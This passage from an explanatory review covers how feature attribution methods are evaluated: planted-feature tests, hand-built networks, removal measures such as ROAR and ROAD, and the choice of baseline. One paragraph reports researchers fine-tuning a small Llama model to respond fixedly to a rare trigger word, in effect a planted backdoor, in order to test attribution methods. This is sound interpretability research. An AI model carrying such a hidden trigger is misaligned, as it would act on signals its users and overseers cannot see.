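BAM tested only model-specific attribution methods. TCAV, which scores whole concepts such as "dog" instead of pixels, showed the largest contrast between the two networks. Among the methods that score pixels, the largest contrast came from GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer. Another test used only the scene network and checked whether a pasted object got less attribution than the scenery it covered. Random scores pass this test about half the time, and GradCAM and plain gradients passed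 most often. Yang and Kim also optimised a patch that still looked like a dog but left a network's output almost unchanged. Most methods other than GradCAM and plain gradients gave the patch much more attribution than the scenery it replaced, in over 80% of images. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input multiply by the pixel values, so a visible patch can raise their scores without affecting the output.

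Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, pointed out that a fall in accuracy after an object is cut out of an image doesn't prove what the network relied on before, because the edited image may be out-of-distribution. They also examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds whose creators had treated the background as the only correct attribution. A network trained on it could reach high accuracy using either the animal or the background alone.

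Researchers took photographs of two bird species and reassigned the labels by coin flip, so nothing in the original photographs predicted the new labels. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the edges. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%, and its chance of scoring 95% on 200 test images is about one in 10⁴⁴.

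Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. They scored each method by the share of its total absolute attribution that fell inside the region where the alteration could appear. They used this region for unaltered images too, because a network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative class.

None of the five methods consistently scored close to 100%. The best, labelled SHAP, averaged 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, and a random map would have scored 40%. The label refers to GradientSHAP, a gradient-based method, so the result is weak evidence about KernelSHAP. LIME was the only model-agnostic method. It did worse on missing watermarks than on visible ones, probably because greying out part of an image can hide a watermark but cannot create one.

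In a test on beer reviews, Zhou and colleagues again assigned the labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, but articles received only 8.6% of its total attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

These experiments prove that the network needs the planted feature, but not that it ignores everything else. Suppose a network computes

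score = 3w + 0.02(b₁ + … + b₁₀₀),

where w is 1 if the watermark is present and −1 if not, and each b is 1 or −1 depending on a background pixel. The background can shift the score by at most 2, so the watermark decides every prediction and the accuracy is 100%. Yet with a zero baseline the correct attributions have absolute values of 3 for the watermark and 0.02 for each of the 100 pixels. The watermark's share is 3/5, so a perfect method would score 60%. The same objection applies to Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, who placed geometric shapes on backgrounds that were equally common in every class. They infer from test accuracies of around 99% that any attribution to the background is an error.

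Comparing one network with itself at different stages of training is less vulnerable to this problem. As accuracy rises, the network must rely more on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the attribution should also rise. Zhou and colleagues saw a consistent rise only for SHAP on watermarks. The trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and alteration. This is better evidence of a fault in the methods than the 69% average.

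When the old labels carry some information, the reference is a range rather than a single number. Suppose the coin is biased so that a fraction r of the labels survive, with r at least 0.5. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the watermark, and at most r with the rest of the photograph alone. The watermark therefore raises accuracy by 0.5 if it is added first and by at least 1 − r if it is added second. Averaging these two gains and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives the watermark a Shapley share of at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.8, any share from 70% to 100% is acceptable. This share is only a rough guide to what the methods should return, because it divides up accuracy over many images, whereas the methods explain single predictions.

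Lee and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to give one fixed response whenever a rare trigger word appeared in the prompt, and trained another version more aggressively on the same task. They scored each method by the attribution on the trigger relative to the total positive attribution.

| Method | Standard version | Aggressively trained version |
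|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation (leave-one-out) | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The four model-agnostic methods all did better than Integrated Gradients, the only model-specific one. Lee and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients' straight-line path from the baseline is unsuitable for text, because nothing exists halfway between two words. Both versions gave the trained response to the trigger every time, so the low scores in the first column are hard to interpret. Feature ablation may have missed the trigger, or the probability of the response may also have depended on other words.

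### Models with weights set by hand

Researchers can know which features a model uses if they set its weights themselves. XAI-Units pairs synthetic data with small neural networks whose weights Lee and colleagues chose by hand, so that each network has one known behaviour. They compare this method to unit testing, in which programmers check one function of a program at a time.

The table gives the mean squared error against the reference attributions for six of these networks. In the cancellation test, a 0/1 feature switches off the effect of another feature. In the changed-weight test, it changes the other feature's weight. In the meaningful-zero test, the output depends on a feature being 0, much as a heart rate of 0 matters to a diagnosis.

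| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Changed weight | Meaningful zero | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
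| LIME (linear regression) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.352 |

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which are model-specific, matched the reference in every test except the cancellation test, where Shapley value sampling did better. When one feature cancels another, the gradients inside the network drop to zero, and the gradient-based methods assign both features an attribution of zero. Gradient times input fails badly when a feature's value of zero is meaningful, because it multiplies the gradient by that value and the attribution is therefore zero.

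KernelSHAP's poor results are more likely due to running it on too few feature sets than to the cause Lee and colleagues give, its use of a linear approximation on nonlinear models. The approximation can't be the whole explanation, because KernelSHAP's regression returns the exact Shapley values of any model when given enough feature sets, and Shapley value sampling estimates the same values with far smaller errors here.

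One test exposed a fault in Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT. Some features in that network add the same amount to the score of every class, so they have no effect on the class probabilities. Every other method gave these features zero, but Captum's DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that the original DeepLIFT paper recommends applying to the scores before they are converted to probabilities. Captum applied it to the probabilities instead. When the step was applied to the scores, the error was zero. The test is strong evidence of a fault because a feature that never affects the output has zero importance under almost every definition.

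Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. In the changed-weight test, the error of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.000 to 0.084, while Shapley value sampling's error was almost unchanged at 0.074. In the cancellation test, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread a cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. But the trained networks reproduced the formulas imperfectly, so the reference attributions were no longer exactly correct for them.

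### Several references for one function

When a model's weights are set by hand, we know exactly which function it computes, but we still have to decide how to divide the credit among its input features. In the smoke-detector example, several different attributions were correctly calculated for the same known function. XAI-Units selects one such attribution by removing features in a fixed order.

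A network that computes max(0, x − 2c), where c = 1 cancels x, outputs 0 at both the input (1, 1) and the zero baseline. The XAI-Units rule for cancellation adds x first, which raises the output by 1, and then c, which lowers it by 1, so the reference attribution is (1, −1). Exact Shapley values average over both orders and give (0.5, −0.5), which would have a mean squared error of 0.25 against this reference. Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0) because the slope is zero along the whole line from the baseline to the input. All three pairs add up to the output of 0.

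For changed weights, XAI-Units uses the opposite order. Suppose x has a weight of 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1, and both features are 1. The rule adds c first, which has no effect while x is zero, and then adds x, which gets the full 3. The reference for (x, c) is therefore (3, 0), but the Shapley values are (2, 1). The errors for Shapley value sampling in these two tests may therefore come largely from the choice of order. Integrated Gradients' perfect score for changed weights also depends on how the network behaves when c is between 0 and 1, which never happens in the data. On the smooth function x(1 + 2c), which has the same weights at c = 0 and c = 1, Integrated Gradients would also give (2, 1).

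In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) set the weights of an image classifier by hand and also had to choose which pixels to count as the right answer. They list four sets: the pixels that affect the score of the true class, those that would affect it if they were different, and the same two sets for the other classes. They chose the first. They also give full credit to each input of an AND but divide it between the active inputs of an OR, whereas Shapley values divide it in both cases.

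The form of the reference can decide which method wins. In their tabular test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a network on three features between 0 and 1, with a positive label whenever

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

One study defined a feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when the feature falls by 0.01, which is almost exactly a hundredth of the gradient. On the study's similarity score, where 1 is perfect, plain gradients scored 0.980, Integrated Gradients 0.642, DeepLIFT 0.636, KernelSHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560.

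The sum of sines shows how much this favours gradients. At the input (0.4, 1, 1), the three terms are 0.294, 0.25 and 0.125. Because each term contains only one feature, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both return exactly these numbers. But a step of 0.01 in each feature changes the first term by 0.0064 and the other two by less than 0.0001, because those two are at the peak of their sine curves, where the slope is zero. The reference would therefore give over 99% of the importance to x₁, and the exact Shapley values would score only about 0.45, even though they correctly describe the change in the function from zero to the input, just as the reference correctly describes the effect of a tiny step.

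The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of the two families. On black-and-white bird silhouettes, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found similarity scores of about 0.38 for plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, compared with 0.34 for KernelSHAP and 0.29 for LIME. On a score that measures how well a method separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, LIME reached 0.93 and KernelSHAP 0.85, while the three gradient-based methods reached at most 0.56. LIME and KernelSHAP used patches of neighbouring pixels, which separated the bird from the background but did not identify the right parts of the bird.

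### From simple tasks to real models

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, but that passing the easy test doesn't guarantee success on the others. The first claim is less certain than it sounds, because Integrated Gradients did worse on the hand-set cancellation network than on the trained one. A hand-set network can isolate a problem that would be less pronounced in a trained network.

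Attribution results also depend on the type of network. XAI-Units includes images of shapes on textured backgrounds, with every shape equally common on every background. Gradient-based methods put about 95% of their attribution on the shape in a convolutional network but only about 70% in a vision transformer, which compares all parts of an image with one another. Planting a behaviour in a model can also change how well it performs other tasks. The Llama version on which feature ablation scored 1.000 solved 8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with about 50% for the original model.

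Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to explain a real model, by training models that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. Using the same architecture and similar data would make the test more like the real task. The known feature should also resemble the kind of fault the user is looking for. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, SHAP detected watermarks better when the text was larger, but people are most likely to miss faint artefacts without help.

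## Experiments that remove features from real inputs

A removal test checks an attribution using a real model and a real input. The tester replaces the features that the attribution ranks highest with baseline values and measures how the output changes. If those features mattered to the prediction, the output should change a lot. The test requires no planted feature or hand-built model and works on any model the tester can run, but its result depends on which measure and baseline the tester chooses.

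### The main measures

Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the output when the features in S keep their values and the rest take baseline values. Deletion removes the features from the highest ranked to the lowest and averages the output along the way. If Tₖ is the set of the k highest-ranked features and N \ Tₖ is the set of all the others, then

deletion = (1/n) Σ v(N \ Tₖ),

where k runs from 1 to n. A lower score is better, because the output should fall quickly. Insertion starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order:

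insertion = (1/n) Σ v(Tₖ).

Here a higher score is better. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency score a single set of features R, such as the two that an attribution ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N \ R)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(R).

Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when R is missing, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only R is left, so lower is better.

These four measures use only the order of the scores. Infidelity also uses their sizes. It subtracts a random change h from the input and compares the actual change in output with the change that the attribution predicts:

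infidelity = average of [ Σ φᵢhᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − h) ) ]².

Lower values are better. The formula multiplies each score φᵢ by the size of the change, which treats the score as a slope. To evaluate contributions, such as Shapley values, a tester must first divide each one by the feature's distance from its baseline.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree even on the three-feature model f = 0.6(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) + 0.3x₃, which outputs 0.9 at (1, 1, 1). Suppose one explanation names only x₁, another names only x₃, and removed features are set to zero. Keeping only x₁ lowers the output by 0.3 and keeping only x₃ lowers it by 0.6, so x₁ has the better (lower) sufficiency score. Removing x₁ doesn't change the output, while removing x₃ lowers it by 0.3, so x₃ has the better (higher) comprehensiveness score.

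Deletion and insertion disagree as well:

| Order of features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The order x₁, x₃, x₂ has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Once x₁ is present, x₂ adds nothing, so the insertion score is better when x₂ is added last. The deletion score is better when x₁ and x₂ are removed consecutively, because the first term falls only when both are gone. The exact Shapley values are all 0.3, so their scores on both measures depend on how the software breaks ties.

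An attribution's infidelity depends on which changes to the input it is averaged over. If h removes one feature at a time, the leave-one-out attribution (0, 0, 0.3) has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.06. If h removes two at a time, the infidelity of leave-one-out rises to 0.12 and that of the Shapley values stays at 0.06.

Whether a higher or lower score is better depends on what the tester records. Huang and Chan recorded how often a language model's predicted class flipped, instead of the probability of the class, so for them a higher deletion score and a lower insertion score are better. They expect Value Zeroing to be the best possible method when the tester records changes in probability, because it directly measures the effect of blanking out a word. But interactions between features can make such a method fall short of the best possible score. In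 the table above, leave-one-out ranks x₃ first and gets an insertion score of 0.7, when 0.8 is possible.

Applied studies often compare an attribution's feature ranking with a random one. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) did this for 30 sales series. On average, the attribution ranking beat the random ranking by 0.217 on deletion and 0.271 on insertion, and both differences were statistically significant for all five random seeds. This is good evidence that the ranking carries information about the forecasting model, but it is not a reason to prefer that attribution method to another that also beats chance.

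### Letting the use decide

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove by example that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite ways. Their example has four features that are either on or off. The model's score is 20 with all four on, and switching a feature on never lowers it. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table gives the results for three attributions, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness applied to the two highest-ranked features.

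| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different method scores best on each measure. The scores are exact and come from one model and one input, so more data or better software could not remove the disagreement between the measures.

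Shanklin and colleagues attribute it to a gap in the idea of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model, but a list of features has no definite meaning. It may mean that the prediction depends on these features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to support it, which sufficiency tests. They write eight published measures in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the rule for combining the results. They argue that the use of the explanation should justify the choice of each part.

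Their test case is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. To pick the reasons, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed grouping the features into factors, such as credit history, and using Shapley values to divide among them the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

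How an explanation will be used helps determine the baseline, or reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should show applicants where they fell short. One of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature.

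It is harder to decide how to credit features that interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5 on their own. The Shapley method assigns 2 points to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But fixing either interacting factor would remove all 4 points, more than fixing late payments or enquiries would. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

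Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, neither would get any credit, as with the two smoke detectors. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open and leave the scoring and combining rules for later work. Their reply therefore gives a convincing way to rule out measures, but two auditors who apply the same law could still choose different measures and rank the same notices differently.

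### How the baseline changes the ranking

After choosing a measure, a tester still needs a baseline. For example, the function f = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 8 at the input (1, 5). The table shows the output before any removal, after removing one feature, and after removing both.

| Baseline | Removing x₁ first | Removing x₂ first |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 8, 5, 0 | 8, 3, 0 |
| (0, 4) | 8, 5, 4 | 8, 7, 4 |

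In a linear model, removing feature i lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where wᵢ is its weight and bᵢ its baseline value. The output falls fastest when features are removed in order of this product, largest first. With a zero baseline, the products for x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 5, so the output falls faster if x₂ is removed first. Changing the baseline to (0, 4) makes them 3 and 1, and the output then falls faster if x₁ is removed first.

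*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) states two propositions about linear models. The first is that when removal means setting a feature to zero, the best order comes from gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks. This is correct, because all four rank the features by wᵢxᵢ. The second is that when removal means adding random noise between 0 and 1, the best order comes from plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

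The noise result has the order backwards. Noise between 0 and 1 raises a feature by 0.5 on average. In the example, altering x₁ first gives average outputs of 9.5 and then 10, while altering x₂ first gives 8.5 and then 10. Lower outputs score better under deletion, so x₂ should go first, but the gradients of 3 and 1 place x₁ first. Plain gradients would be the best choice if the noise lay between −1 and 0. With noise centred on zero, every order would tie because the average output of a linear model would not change. The correction does not change the broader conclusion that, even for a linear model, the winning method depends on the baseline.

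A removal test can therefore favour a method only because the method and the tester use the same baseline. On a linear model, leave-one-out removal, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all return wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the baseline value they are given for feature i. They get the best possible score if the tester uses the same baseline. If they use zeros and the tester uses the average of the data, they can score worse than another method, even though every attribution is calculated correctly.

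Picard and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real networks. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs. They repeated the tests with different baselines, including black, average colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The methods' deletion ranking changed greatly with the baseline. Their insertion ranking, which the team measured with 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations, was much more stable. On a vision transformer, insertion was less stable than on ResNet50, and deletion was again unreliable.

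Symmetric relevance gain, the insertion score minus the deletion score, had looked stable in earlier work by other researchers. When Picard and colleagues tested it with ten baselines and 12 methods, its ranking of the methods also depended on the baseline. They suspect that the earlier tests lacked baselines that remove a lot of information.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

The stability of insertion is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems. Picard and colleagues used the network's internal features to measure how far each altered image was from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Deletion starts with the intact photograph, so the high outputs that dominate its score come from lightly altered images. Insertion starts with a blank or noisy image, and they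 argue that it mainly rewards methods that bring the image closer to the training data in few steps. The same method could therefore win under several baselines without being the most faithful.

Other work supports this doubt about insertion. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised attribution maps directly for the insertion score and reports that a network can be highly confident about black inputs with no content. A high score shows that the restored pixels are enough to make the network confident on that series of altered images, but not that the network used them in the same way on the original photograph. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) studied networks that assign a class to every pixel. A method that measures the effects of altering image regions had the best deletion results, but a gradient method had the best insertion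 results on both datasets. Insertion tended to favour broader maps, so the paper treats it as an additional check and does not rank methods by it alone.

A good baseline should remove information without producing an input unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues measured both properties and found that the existing baselines that removed more information, judged by the fall in the network's class scores, also took the images further from the training data. A plain image is not necessarily neutral to a network either, since ResNet50 confidently assigned classes to several images made up entirely of baseline.

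Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model can make the test give the wrong result. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution marks the snow, the tester removes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The output barely changes, so the correct attribution gets a bad score.

Picard and colleagues instead compute a baseline image for each network, adjusting the image until the inputs to the network's last layer are close to zero. This gave a better trade-off than the existing baselines, so it is a reasonable choice. But the experiment had no known ranking of methods to compare against, so it could not show that the new baseline ranks them more accurately. The calculation also may not find the best possible image, and the test differs between networks that have different baseline images.

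### ROAR: retraining after removal

ROAR (remove and retrain) deals with out-of-distribution inputs by including them in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They calculated an attribution for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better attribution, because the removed pixels carried more of the information needed for the task.

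A test on ImageNet photographs shows why retraining matters. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on such images, not because information was missing. In a simpler test, only 4 of 16 features were informative. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking of the features made accuracy fall quickly, as a good ranking would. With retraining, accuracy under the worst ranking stayed level until the informative features began to be removed.

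On three image datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals) all did worse than removing pixels at random. Averaging their scores over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Squaring the scores without averaging them brought the three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring does not change the order of positive scores, so part of the original failure probably came from ranking pixels with strongly negative scores last.

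ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. A smaller study, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), needed 120 runs to test eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats. That was too many for ImageNet, so the study used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

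A more basic objection is that the retrained network is not the one the attribution explains. The decision tree described earlier predicts y = x₁ + x₂ from x₁ alone, because x₂ always equals x₁. A correct attribution for this tree ranks x₁ first. After the tester removes x₁, a new tree learns to use x₂ and still predicts every label correctly. ROAR therefore gives the correct attribution no credit, the same score it would give one that wrongly ranked x₂ first.

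Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model and that features can be redundant. They reply that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network too, and that testing several removal levels should reveal when a whole group of redundant features has gone. This argument is reasonable for networks that use most of the available information, but weak when a network has missed a useful feature. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset, which makes it closer to a test of whether attributions are true of the data than of whether they are true of the model.

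### ROAD and the shape of the removed area

Retraining also introduces a source of error, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identify in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, and removing it leaves a grey hole. The retrained network can use the position of the hole to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good attribution a low score.

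They separate this leak from the quantity of interest using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M is the mask of removed pixels and x′ is the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left-hand side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The tester wants to measure only the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that cannot be recovered from the altered image. When every removed pixel has the same colour, a network can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is close to zero and the information leaked through the mask counts in full.

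The leak was large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a network given only the masks from one attribution method, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

ROAD (remove and debias) makes the mask harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Where missing pixels touch, it solves their equations together. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when they filled the missing pixels with a fixed colour and 0.61 when they used the neighbour average.

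The neighbour average also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a fixed colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining. It took 33 seconds to score one method, while ROAR took 3,903 seconds on the same hardware.

The two removal orders test different properties, so agreement between them is a weaker standard than accuracy. In the three-feature example, the order x₁, x₃, x₂ correctly ranks best on insertion and worst on deletion. Rong and colleagues accept this point and note that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

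Both ROAR and ROAD also reward compact areas of removal. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed pixels from photographs of 200 bird species without using any attribution. In one condition they removed scattered random pixels, and in the other a single random rectangle of the same total area. The retrained networks had these accuracies:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
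|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 70% | 68% | 17% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A random rectangle contains no information about the network, yet as an explanation it scores far better on ROAR than random pixels do. This may be another reason SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that those two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image.

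Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps. Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Because the blurring used only the maps themselves, it could not add information about the network, a result known as the data processing inequality. The blurred maps could still be more accurate, because smoothing can bring a noisy estimate closer to the truth. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of a bias, because it was not an estimate of anything. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness alongside its ROAR score.

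### Preparing the model for missing features

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the network once, on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, rather than leaving the network alone or retraining it for every attribution method. The test then removes a random portion of the features that an attribution ranks highest, but never a larger share of the input than was missing during fine-tuning. Because the masks used for fine-tuning do not depend on any attribution, they cannot leak its choices into the network.

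Zheng and colleagues also tested the measure itself. They replaced increasing shares of an attribution map with random noise and assumed that noisier versions are worse. A good measure should rank the versions in that order. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure's ranking and the known order when the tester removes the most important pixels. Signs are set so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are datasets of small photographs. Partial removal means the F-Fidelity test without fine-tuning.

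| Measure | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, GradCAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Partial removal | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The GradCAM results on CIFAR-100 are the most informative. Plain removal and ROAR gave the noisier maps better scores, and F-Fidelity was the only measure to get the order mostly right. In the other three columns, partial removal did as well as F-Fidelity, so much of the gain there came from removing less rather than from fine-tuning. On a sentiment dataset of short film reviews, plain removal also recovered the order perfectly.

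This check covers damaged copies of a single map. It is good evidence that a measure can detect noise, but GradCAM and LIME maps also differ in shape and smoothness, so the bias towards compact areas could still affect a comparison between them. The fine-tuned copy is also a different network from the one that produced the attribution, though it should be closer to the original than a network trained from scratch.

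Most removal tests also leave the user to choose how many features count as the explanation. Zheng and colleagues assume that features fall into groups whose members are equally important, and that the attribution ranks the groups correctly. They prove that, under these conditions, the F-Fidelity score rises as the set of features grows to cover the most important group, and falls once the set is large enough. The turning point can then indicate the size of that group.

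A developer can avoid changing the model for the experiment by training it on inputs with missing features before explaining it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words, on its final task with some of the words masked. The model that makes the predictions has therefore already been trained on masked inputs. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were in-distribution for the model. The incomplete birds in the FunnyBirds training images serve the same purpose.

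This addresses the out-of-distribution problem most directly, but only someone who controls the training can do it. An auditor with access to a finished model has to use a fine-tuned copy or a carefully chosen baseline. Removal scores are also quick to calculate on a model prepared this way, so the same paper searches for the order of words with the best score instead of relying on an attribution method. The search is approximate, and leave-one-out removal occasionally did better.

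## Agreement among methods, among measures and with people

A removal test requires a justified choice of measure and baseline, so many users skip it and look for agreement instead. They run two or three attribution methods and trust the features that all of them rank highly. Researchers look for a method that does well on many faithfulness measures, and doctors compare a heatmap with the part of the scan they would examine themselves. These checks can be run on any real model, but agreement can come from a shared mistake, and disagreement does not always indicate an error.

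### Agreement among methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies who used attribution methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly looked at the top five to ten features, their order and their signs. All but one thought that the sizes of scores from different methods could not be compared, because LIME, for example, returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the output.

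The team turned these answers into six agreement scores. Four of them compare the k features with the largest scores, ignoring signs when choosing them, and two compare the ranking of any features the user selects. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision. One gives income 5, debt −4, credit history 2 and age 1. The other gives income 6, credit history 3, debt 2 and age 1. With k = 3, and with all four features in the last two rows, the scores are:

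| Score | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three features that the lists have in common | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are also in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.80 |
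| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.83 |

Anyone who reports only feature agreement would call these explanations identical, although they disagree about whether debt counted for or against the applicant.

The scores also have different chance levels. With n features, two random rankings have an expected score of k/n on feature agreement and 1/n on rank agreement. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 for a dataset with seven features, so random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement and 0.14 on rank agreement. They treat any score below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement, a threshold that random rankings nearly reach on feature agreement but fall far below on rank agreement.

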